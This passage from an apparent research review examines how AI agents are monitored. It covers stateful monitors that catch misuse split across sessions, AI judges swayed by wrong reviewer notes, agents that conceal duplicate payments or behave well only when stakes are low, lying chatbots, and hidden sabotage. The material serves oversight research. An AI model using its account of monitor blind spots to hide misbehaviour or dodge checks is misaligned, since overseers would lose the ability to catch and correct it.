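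*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared judges that read accounts written by a small Qwen model. In one test, a copy of the writer had a normalised gain of 51.5% over its own baseline with shuffled evidence, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had 73.3%. The copy did not gain more than DeepSeek in any comparison. DeepSeek is much more capable, so the copy may have had an advantage too small to offset the difference in ability.

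A developer who uses a copy of the agent as the judge can place the agent's record in a new conversation without naming the agent. In the code-review test, GPT-5 judged its own fixes this way with an AUROC of 0.99, so a copy can be an accurate judge, at least of code that either works or doesn't. Some researchers still avoid using a copy. *SurvAIval* (2026), which tests whether agents resist being shut down or replaced, uses Claude Haiku 5.5 as its judge but switches to a second AI judge whenever Haiku was the agent. The two judges agreed on 96.1% of all 6,944 episodes, so this precaution probably changed few results.

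### Using the name without showing it

A designer can use a model's identity without showing it to the monitor. The monitor scores each run without the model's name, and the designer then adjusts the score using the model's known rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a company has enough reviewers to examine every run with at least a 1 in 5 chance of being bad. With the two invented models, it would send the riskier model's flagged runs to a person, since 65% of them are bad. Only 8% of the safer model's flagged runs are bad, so they could go to a cheaper second check first. This method applies the rate once and explicitly, and it keeps the model's reputation from affecting the monitor's score.

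If the monitor needs a fact about the agent to interpret a cue, such as that the program creates temporary files in every session, the designer can supply that fact without naming the model. When nobody has measured a model's base rate, there is little legitimate reason to use its name in a verdict, and the evidence from labels favours hiding it, though that evidence comes mostly from judgements of writing. No study appears to have compared overseers who see an agent's name and an accurate base rate with overseers who see neither, so we don't know whether people or monitors would use the rate as Bayes' rule requires.

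## Does it help to know what the agent did before?

An agent's history can help an overseer in two ways. For example, an agent might pay Ben twice and not apologise. If all its earlier duplicate payments also went to Ben, they may be parts of a single theft, and the earlier tasks are direct evidence about this one. If the agent usually apologised after a duplicate payment, the earlier tasks aren't part of the act, but they can change how the overseer interprets the missing apology.

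In the lens model, showing an overseer how the parts of a plan connect raises predictability, because the overseer can see more of what it has to judge. A record of past conduct is more like knowing which AI model is acting, because it gives the overseer a prior estimate of how often the agent behaves a certain way.

### One plan spread over several sessions

In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code against thirty targets by dividing the work into tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built to do this while the sessions are still running.

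The researchers first simulated the misuse by having one model split a forbidden security exercise into small jobs and give them to agents in separate accounts. At modest false-alarm rates, a monitor that read one session at a time caught nearly every attack carried out within a single session, but only about 20% of those split across accounts.

The new monitor is "stateful", meaning that it keeps information from earlier sessions. It handles each request in four steps:

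1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares the embedding with the average of each existing group of sessions. It adds the request to the nearest group, or starts a new group if none is close.
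4. If the request looks suspicious enough, or its group has collected several moderately suspicious sessions, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related ones and decides whether to refuse it.

Few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

The researchers hid their attacks among recorded coding and web conversations, with 10 or 100 ordinary conversations for each attack. Both monitors used GPT-4.1-mini. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, and the false-alarm rate was the share of ordinary conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

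| Ordinary conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One session at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

When set to catch 85% of attacks in the larger mixture, the stateful monitor had a false-alarm rate of 4.30%, compared with 9.01% for the ordinary monitor. Across 27,200 harmless conversations, the stateful monitor would wrongly interrupt about 1,170 and the ordinary one about 2,450. The stateful monitor also caught attacks up to 31% sooner.

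These gains can't come only from flagging more readily, because the stateful monitor also caught more attacks at settings where its false-alarm rate was equal or lower. Some of the improvement might come from simply reading doubtful requests a second time. But the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, which suggests that the history itself helped. Adding more text from the same conversation stopped helping after about 8,000 tokens.

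Brown and colleagues say their monitor does not solve the problem. It works only if the pieces of an attack leave enough related evidence, and a determined attacker can still hide that evidence and complete part of a task. The monitor's advantage also narrows as the volume of ordinary traffic grows very large. The traffic was simulated, and a real provider may have far more than 100 ordinary conversations for each harmful one.

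A simpler design gives a monitor every session to read in order. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this on two sets of 54 scenarios. One set included attacks that a monitor could recognise only by comparing sessions. On that set, both the monitor that read everything and a monitor that judged each session alone caught about half the share of attacks they caught on the other set. The full record fitted easily within the model's reading limit, so missing text doesn't explain the drop. A monitor that received only the 50 fragments ranked most suspicious did best on both sets. This agrees with the finding that monitors overlook evidence in long records, but the test was small and used only Claude models.

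Azarafrooz also argues that a monitor should connect users' requests, not the logs of what happened afterwards. An attacker's goal shapes the request, the request shapes the agent's actions, and the actions shape the log. Information about the goal can be lost at each stage but not gained:

I(goal; request) ≥ I(goal; actions) ≥ I(goal; log)

This holds only if the goal affects the actions through the request alone, as when a user misuses an obedient agent. When the agent itself decides to hide a duplicate payment, the user's request contains no sign of that decision, so the overseer needs the log.

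### When a record of conduct is informative

An agent's record is most useful when it covers the same model version doing the same kind of work, includes every run, and uses outcomes that someone checked. A record can fall short on any of these conditions.

**The model version may have changed.** If an agent has 3,000 clean runs but a new model version did only the last 100, only those 100 are evidence about the new version. It could still plausibly misbehave in up to 3 of every 100 runs.

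**The task may have changed.** If an agent has spent a year only summarising documents, its clean record is no evidence that it will handle payments correctly, because it has never made one.

**The record may be selective.** Five duplicate payments are a much higher error rate among 40 payments than among 40,000, but a file of incidents contains only the five. A record of flags is even less reliable, because a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% will flag about ten of an agent's 1,000 good runs. If the monitor then counts those ten flags against the agent, it will flag more runs and the record will get worse, although the agent has not changed. Brown and colleagues had a related problem in an early version of their monitor, where ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused many false alarms.

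**The agent may behave well only while little is at stake.** Suppose that 1 agent in 100 misbehaves at random in 1% of its tasks, and another 1 in 100 misbehaves only when a large sum is involved. The first kind has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 small tasks without misbehaving, so a clean record almost rules it out. The second kind would get through all of them, as a trustworthy agent would. After 1,000 clean tasks, the chance that the agent is of the second kind is still about 1 in 100. More small tasks won't lower that chance, but observing the agent when the stakes are high, or appear to be, could.

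### What an earlier conviction does to a verdict

Courts must similarly decide whether jurors should hear about a defendant's earlier crimes. Wissler and Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, gave 160 adults a two-page summary of a trial for either car theft or murder. The evidence in each case was deliberately ambiguous, and only the defendant's record varied. Twenty people read each version.

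| Earlier conviction | Guilty votes, car theft | Guilty votes, murder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 35% | 50% | 42.5% |
| Same crime | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| The other crime | 70% | 35% | 52.5% |
| Perjury | 70% | 50% | 60% |

The summaries that mentioned a conviction told readers to use it only to decide whether to believe the defendant's testimony. If readers had followed this instruction, a perjury conviction should have led to the most guilty votes. A conviction for the same crime led to more, and the defendant's credibility ratings didn't differ reliably between versions. Readers seem to have treated the record as evidence of what the defendant tends to do. But the groups were small and the pattern was uneven. In the murder case, readers voted guilty less often when the defendant had a conviction for car theft than when the defendant had no record.

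Other experiments mostly agree. In *The Silence Penalty*, Bellin (2018) ran a study with 400 mock jurors. They convicted 82% of the time when the defendant had committed a similar crime before, and 73% when the earlier crime was a dissimilar one involving dishonesty. Bellin also cites an experiment by Greene and Dodge in which an earlier burglary raised the likelihood of conviction for bank robbery from 17% to 40%. In *Convictions Based on Character*, Cicchini and White (2018) told one group of mock jurors that the defendant was certainly the person involved, if there had been a crime at all. A second group instead received weaker evidence of identity, a somewhat similar earlier conviction, which should have made them less likely to convict. They convicted 48.0% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the first group.

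The legal scholars Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen dispute this consensus and call the experiments contradictory. Bellin replies that three of the four studies they cite against the consensus concerned illegally recorded conversations, not earlier crimes. In the fourth, a co-defendant let slip the conviction, so jurors had reason to doubt it. *Modelling the effects of crime type and evidence on judgments about guilt* (Beskind, Pearson and colleagues, 2018) gives better evidence that the effect can be small. It found that people gave a defendant's criminal history much less weight than expected.

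Predictions about a defendant seem to matter less than past convictions. In *Justice at Risk?*, De Beuf, van Es and colleagues (2025) told some readers of an assault case that the defendant had a high or low risk of reoffending. In three experiments with a total of 679 people, these labels did not affect the share of guilty verdicts. But people told the risk was low found the defendant's claim of innocence more believable, while a high-risk label made no difference compared with no label. If overseers react the same way, a reassuring summary of an agent's past could make them more willing to believe its reports.

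An incomplete record can be worse than none. In *Evidence Law's Blind Spots*, Macleod (2023) varied the defendant's race and what mock jurors learned about an earlier conviction. When jurors heard nothing about a conviction, they rated Black and white defendants equally likely to be guilty. When they learned that there was a conviction but not what it was for, they rated the Black defendant more likely to be guilty, apparently because they used a stereotype to fill in the missing details. The difference disappeared when they learned that the crime had been violent, because this raised their suspicion of the white defendant more. An overseer who reads only "one previous incident" might similarly fill in the details from the model's reputation.

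These experiments measured how a defendant's record affected jurors' judgments. They couldn't measure accuracy because the cases had no correct verdict, so nobody can calculate d′ or say whether the jurors gave the record too much weight. Under Bayes' rule, a relevant record should affect an estimate of guilt. The law restricts such evidence partly to be fair to defendants, a concern that may not apply to an AI agent.

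### An earlier opinion in front of an AI judge

AI overseers often receive a run with a note about it, such as a reviewer's comment or a label from a cheaper monitor. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the note is wrong. Four AI judges had to decide whether agents had completed tasks from five collections. The judges could read the whole trajectory, run code and inspect the files or database that the agent had changed.

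Each judge assessed every run three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a note contradicting that verdict. A weak note came from someone who had only skimmed the run and thought the agent might not have finished. A strong note gave a senior expert's confident conclusion. Averaged over all combinations of judge and collection, the weak note overturned 11% of correct verdicts and the strong one 31%. A judge's verdict on the same run can also change without any note, and taking the majority of three only partly removes this variation, so some of the 11% may be due to chance.

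The strong note had very different effects on judges that were about equally accurate without it:

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Notes against correct verdicts only | Notes against every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

In the last column, the notes also challenged wrong verdicts, and some of the judges' changes were corrections. Sonnet's corrections and new errors cancelled out.

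On four of the five collections, notes that the agent had failed led judges to reverse more correct verdicts than notes that it had succeeded. For an overseer trying to catch failed work, such notes would usually add more false alarms than misses. On the fifth collection, a set of software repairs, judges were more easily persuaded to accept faulty work than to reject sound work.

The judges often had the evidence they needed. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 records into a database, then marked the run as failed because the expert's note said it was unsuccessful. In two thirds to three quarters of the Claude judges' new errors, the judge similarly found the right answer and then deferred to the note. The other two judges more often stopped looking too early or invented a fault. An expert's opinion is useful to a judge that can't check the work, but it should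 count for very little once the judge has checked it. In lens terms, the judges' matching fell because they gave the note too much weight compared with what they had seen.

Telling Sonnet not to rely on notes from earlier reviews reduced the share of its correct verdicts that the notes turned wrong from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that they corrected from 30% to 12%. The wording of the note also mattered in another test, where Sonnet marked which kinds of error a failed run contained. When told in a note that the run contained certain errors, Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked, compared with 22% to 24% when told to check for those errors.

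Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested the effect of a prior opinion about the run being judged, not of a true record of the agent's earlier runs. Their results show that an AI judge can give outside information too much weight even when it can check the facts, but not how it would use accurate information about the agent's past. A designer who gives a monitor an agent's history might still do better to write "check whether the agent reported every payment" than "this agent conceals payments".

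No published experiment appears to have given overseers an AI agent's true past record and measured whether their verdicts improved. The stateful monitor used real earlier sessions, but it grouped them by content across many accounts and kept no record of any one agent's conduct. There is little evidence from practice either. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

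### Repeated success and less checking

A good record can also lead an overseer to collect less evidence. Someone who has approved a hundred of an agent's payments without trouble may stop opening the bank's list. Psychologists call this complacency, a familiar concern for people who supervise autopilots and other automated systems.

The evidence that an agent's record of success makes its overseers miss more errors is indirect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed a much smaller share of silent defects when a correct task came between a visible failure and the defect. In the study Anthropic commissioned, testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, after approving many harmless ones. Neither study varied the agent's record of success while holding everything else constant, so the defects that followed correct tasks may have been harder, and the testers may have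 been tired.

Checking a reliable agent less often can sensibly save time. But an overseer who opens the bank's list for only one payment in ten, chosen at random, will catch only about a tenth of the duplicates that way. The record also becomes less informative, because unchecked payments enter it as successes. Suppose the overseer has approved 200 payments and checked 20 of them, all correct. Those 20 checks leave error rates of up to 15% plausible, whereas 200 correct checks would have made a rate above 1.5% unlikely. The other 180 approvals add no evidence unless someone would have noticed the errors in some other way.

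## Do overseers rely on the cues that matter, and how could one find out?

A monitor's accuracy alone can't show which cue it relied on. Suppose a monitor flags the run in which the agent paid Ben twice. It may have flagged the run because the agent's report didn't match the bank's list, or because it flags every run that contains the word "pending". If most duplicate payments in a test follow a "pending" reply, a monitor using either cue will score well, but one that relies on the word will fail at a bank that uses a different word.

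### Asking the overseer

The obvious way to find out is to ask overseers which cues they rely on. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements and instead explain them with plausible theories, so their explanations are accurate only when those theories happen to be correct. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this kind of self-knowledge on a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of AI answers, such as being factual, mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers.

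Features that the survey never mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly related to the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities. People who said a quality mattered to them didn't favour answers that scored higher on its text-based measure, but they did favour answers from models that other participants saw as strong in that quality. A gap between stated reasons and ratings can therefore mean that people lack insight, or that the researchers measured the wrong thing. Specific remarks were more informative than general priorities. People who asked for shorter answers in their comments did give length less weight.

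AI judges' explanations are no more reliable as a guide to the cues they use. Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges hardly ever mentioned the source labels that swayed them. They also labelled texts as dating from 1950 or 2025. Swapping these dates on short stories shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. On factual answers, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations, yet swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points.

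A judge can also claim to use a cue that it mostly ignores. When Weller and Barkett had models assess loan applicants, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases. That status had between 3% and 15% of the total weight in its decisions, depending on the instructions.

### Estimating the weights from the judgements

One alternative is to code the cues in each case and regress the overseer's judgements on them, as the lens model equation requires. The regression weights are then estimated from the overseer's decisions, not its stated reasons.

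*Whose Alignment?*, by Weller and Barkett, does this for language models and organisations. Its first part uses 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded 45 yes-or-no features of each case, such as delays or problems with legal counsel. The researchers used the decisions of the court and of ten models on these cases to estimate the weight each gave to the features. They then compared the court's weights with each model's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. This resembles matching, except that matching compares the predictions that the weights produce, not the weights.

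Similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Across the ten models, each under three sets of instructions, its correlation with accuracy was 0.85. Some correlation is expected because a model that weights the facts as the court does will tend to reach the court's decisions. But the link can be much weaker, as in the loan study of five models, where the correlation of 0.77 fell to 0.36 when the researchers left out GPT-5.4-nano.

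In the loan task, a weighted sum of the facts was right in 71.5% of new cases, while none of the five models got above 54%. Yet a regression could predict each model's decisions from those facts with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94. The models were therefore highly consistent, and the problem was how much weight they gave each fact. More facts about each applicant would probably not have helped them.

Telling a model which facts the organisation weighted most sometimes helped. Similarity to the court rose by 0.91 for GPT-5.4-nano and by 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the loan study, every model moved towards the lender, but none reached a similarity above 0.21. The models gave more weight to facts such as the length of the loan but didn't adopt the lender's reliance on sex and foreign-worker status, which may be a good thing. Feedback about a model's own errors was riskier. After being told that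 it approved too few applicants, Grok 4.1 Fast approved 99.5% of applicants.

GPT-5.4-mini coded the court cases and also matched the court most closely, so a study of overseers would do better to exclude its coders from the comparison.

A regression gives a cue a low weight whether the judge failed to notice it or noticed it and thought it unimportant. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases by asking 21 models which of two answers was better overall, and then which had more of each of 87 qualities, one at a time. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on the separate qualities 85.9% of the time, with two badly biased judges and all inconsistent replies excluded. Agreement was lower on some qualities that matter a great deal in oversight, at 66% for the correctness of the final answer and 64% for factual accuracy.

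Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's verdicts on the qualities and fitted new weights for them using a set of reference labels. On new pairs, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. If a monitor detects the right qualities but weighs them badly, a developer may be able to correct it this way without retraining. However, the pairs mostly involved preferences between answers, and nobody seems to have tried this on agents' misbehaviour.

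### Changing one cue and holding the rest fixed

An experiment that changes one cue at a time avoids the problem of correlated cues. The source-label experiments did this, and Brown and colleagues did it by adding a misleading reviewer's note to an otherwise unchanged run. An experiment can also vary the judge's instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) had four models judge the same 150 agent trajectories under safety policies that differed in wording but not in meaning. The rewording reversed some verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four to rewording with one policy and the most sensitive with another, so a developer has to run this test on the policy it uses.

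Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, distinguish whether a cue predicts the labelled error from whether the judge follows that cue. Their judges had to name the step at which an agent went wrong. In one collection, the benchmark's makers had caused an error in each of 311 runs of a text game by inserting an instruction at a single step. The steps after the error contained no written reasoning, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was right in 310 runs. A simple word-based classifier that assessed each step in isolation was right in all 311. GPT-4.1, given whole runs, found 58.8% of the errors.

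The cue was thus almost perfectly valid. To find out who used it, Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, which moved the end of the reasoning to step 30 and left the error where it was. Their measure of cue following is

F = Pr[ f(τ(X)) = c(τ(X)) | f(X) = c(X) and c(τ(X)) ≠ c(X) ]

Here X is the original run, τ(X) is the altered run, f is the step the judge names and c is the step the cue points to. Suppose the reasoning in X ends at step 12 and the judge names step 12. If the alteration moves the end of the reasoning to step 30 and the judge then names step 30, it has followed the cue. F is the share of such cases in which the judge follows the cue.

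| Judge | Accuracy on original runs | Change when the cue moved | Answers that followed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | −4.2 points | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | −9.0 points | None |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the labels (two versions) | 99.7–100% | −30.9 and −35.7 points | At most 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the labels (two versions) | 99.7–100% | −97.7 and −99.0 points | At most 8.4% |

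The trained judges had clearly learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped, because their accuracy fell sharply when that point moved. The added text can't explain much of the loss, since Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points with the same text before training. The trained judges seldom named step 30, and most of their wrong answers were other steps late in the run. A researcher who looked only at F would have missed this dependence, so researchers also need to report the change in accuracy.

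On the original runs, the trained judges beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points. Anyone choosing a judge from that score would have picked one that relied on a shortcut. The other collections in the audit had different weaknesses. In one, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read one turn at a time each found 82 of 163 failures, but they tied only because of the test's mix of planted and natural errors. The classifier found more of the planted errors (66% against 48%) and far fewer of the natural ones (20% against 55%). In another, blaming every agent in a conversation scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%, although GPT-4.1 named exactly the right agents much more often (20.7% against 1.5%).

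Xu and Gao can't tell whether the planted errors contained traces of having been planted or were just stated plainly enough for a careful reader to notice. Many experiments on monitors also use planted misbehaviour, so some of the monitors' accuracy may come from similar traces.

### Errors on different kinds of misbehaviour

A monitor's errors are also some evidence of which cues it relies on. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one bad and one good response to the same kind of task. The bad responses broke a safety rule or exceeded a permission, gave in to a hint or a user's opinion, or exploited a loophole in the task's scoring.

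Monitors missed violations of safety rules and permissions least often, and these are usually visible in the text. Requiring monitors to quote evidence for each flag reduced these misses further but sharply increased false alarms. Monitors missed many responses that gave in to a hint, though they raised few false alarms of this kind, and having to quote evidence made little difference. The hint's influence may be spread over a whole line of reasoning, with no single sentence to quote. On loopholes, misses and false alarms were both moderate and varied widely between monitors.

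This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that monitors rely heavily on evidence they can point to. A strict criterion for flagging can also produce many misses and few false alarms. Across the 22 monitors, miss rates and false-alarm rates had a correlation of −0.54, so the monitors differed partly in how readily they flagged.

The problem is clearer in trained monitors. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to 0, with only 3% false alarms, but it missed 86% of the loopholes exploited in programming tasks. It had apparently learned cues specific to insecure code. Training on examples of a model giving in to hints produced a monitor that rarely missed anything but flagged 64% to 93% of good responses. This looks more like a lower threshold for flagging than a better use of cues.

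### People and monitors on the same cases

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full lens-model study of AI oversight. It used a detective game that visitors played at a science festival. Each player questioned two chatbots about an incident, such as a stolen password. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but one was allowed to lie. After asking each chatbot up to four questions, the player decided which one was the liar.

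Players were right in 56.6% of 415 games. A regression on four features of the chatbots' wording was right in 75.6% of games it had not been fitted to. The liar answered with a question three times as often as the honest chatbot did, and hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the honest chatbot. Players who used all eight questions did no better than average (56.4%), and those who accused a chatbot directly did worse than those who didn't (50.6% against 60.2%).

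The regression on four features therefore did much better than the players. This differs from the research on human liars, where Hartwig and Bond found that the cues were weak and that people used them fairly well. The gap fits the suspicion that habits learned from judging people transfer poorly to AI. But Candussio and colleagues didn't regress the players' choices on the same four features, so it's unclear whether the players overlooked the signs, misread them or used them inconsistently. The regression also learned from hundreds of labelled games, and the signs may be specific to one model following one set of instructions.

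*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) has the best direct comparison between people and a monitor. Three to five members of the public answered each question, and GPT-5-mini answered it 20 times. The table gives the accuracy of the majority answer on three sets of questions about deception.

| Set | Questions | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
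| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by agents) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% |

Over all 184 questions, people were right 66% of the time and the model 73%, a gap that could be due to chance, but they made different mistakes. In SHADE-Arena, people spotted signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. This suggests that they paid attention to different cues and that combining their judgments could be more accurate than using either alone. But it is hard to know which to believe in a given case, because confidence didn't predict whether an answer was right on these three sets. Showing people the model's two most likely answers didn't solve this. On the questions where the model was least confident, seeing these answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the model was right and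 by a statistically insignificant 5 points when it was wrong.

*PreAct-Bench* tests whether overseers can predict if an innocent-looking start will lead to something unethical. People seem to be better at this, with an average F1 score of 0.91 compared with 0.84 for Gemma 3 27B. But they judged only 40 of the 200 trajectories in each field, and the researchers removed the results of anyone who scored below 0.3. The scale is also misleading because half of the trajectories were bad, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.67. One small model had exactly that score in all five fields.

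High agreement between people and monitors doesn't show that either relies on the cues that matter. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a monitor flagged 89% of the responses that most human annotators called deceptive, and 11% of those they called honest. These responses had no independent truth label, so the same cues may have misled both the people and the monitor.

### A study that would answer the question

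*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists several open questions about human auditors: how they can stay attentive when nearly everything they see is harmless, how well they can review unfamiliar code, and whether people can judge an AI's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone. A single study could address these questions and also measure the parts of the lens model. The figures in this outline are only illustrative.

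1. Researchers collect 300 bad runs and 3,000 good ones. Some of the misbehaviour is planted and some arose naturally. The labels come from checks of files, accounts and databases, never from the agent's reasoning.
2. Two coders, who know neither the labels nor any overseer's verdict, record about 20 cues in every run. The list includes comparisons, such as whether the agent's report contradicts the record.
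3. The researchers assign 150 people to each of five context conditions: a single action, the full trajectory, the trajectory with reasoning, the same with the model's name, and the same with the agent's history. Each person judges 200 runs, two of them bad. Every good run appears about ten times, so 1% of what people see is bad.
4. Each monitor judges all 3,300 runs under the same five conditions and instructions, and the analysis counts each good run about ten times.
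5. The researchers estimate the weights on half of the tasks and test them on the other half. They give bad and good runs equal total weight when they calculate the lens terms, and use the realistic proportion to work out how many flags would be right.
6. In a sample of runs, they change one cue at a time. They might rewrite the agent's closing message in a more confident tone without altering its facts.

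This would take 750 people, fewer than the 1,053 testers in the study Anthropic commissioned. With only two bad runs per person, the weights would describe each group rather than its members, and disagreement between people would appear as inconsistency. Chen and colleagues found that even a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate personal weights well. Showing everyone ten runs twice would show how much of the inconsistency comes from people contradicting themselves.

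The researchers could answer AISI's question about attention by giving another group the same runs with half of them bad. Comparing d′ and the criterion between the two groups would show whether people who see mostly harmless runs stop noticing the signs or just become reluctant to act on them. The researchers could answer the question about unfamiliar code similarly, by assigning some reviewers to code they know and others to code they don't.

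The next table shows three invented results for an overseer in one context condition, and the remedy that would suit each. The hit rates are calculated from the lens terms, assuming that C is 0 and that suspicion scores follow the bell curves used to define d′.

| Remedy | Re | G | Rs | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More context | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 4% | 1% |
| Training in cue use | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 5% | 1% |
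| A less strict criterion | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 25% | 0.1% |

The first two rows have nearly identical hit and false-alarm rates, so someone who saw only those rates couldn't choose between the remedies. When Re is low, the overseer is using its cues well but has too little evidence. More context is worth providing only if Re is higher in one of the richer conditions, measured on runs not used to estimate the weights. If it isn't, either the extra material doesn't contain the missing evidence or the coders left the relevant cue off their list.

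When G is low, the overseer has the evidence but misuses it, so a longer record might make its judgments worse. The researchers could ask the overseer about each cue separately, as Cao and colleagues did. An overseer that can't say whether the report contradicts the bank's list needs help finding the cue, such as a hint that marks the relevant lines. One that sees the contradiction but passes the run anyway needs to weight the cues differently. The researchers could then use the runs with one altered cue to check whether the remedy changed which cues the overseer relies on.

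In the last row, the overseer distinguishes bad runs from good ones well but rarely flags any. If it relaxed its criterion until it flagged 1% of good runs, its hit rate would rise from 25% to 53%. In 10,000 runs with 100 bad ones, it would catch 53 bad runs instead of 25, with about 99 false alarms instead of 10. Reviewing the additional flagged runs would take time, but the change requires no extra context or training.
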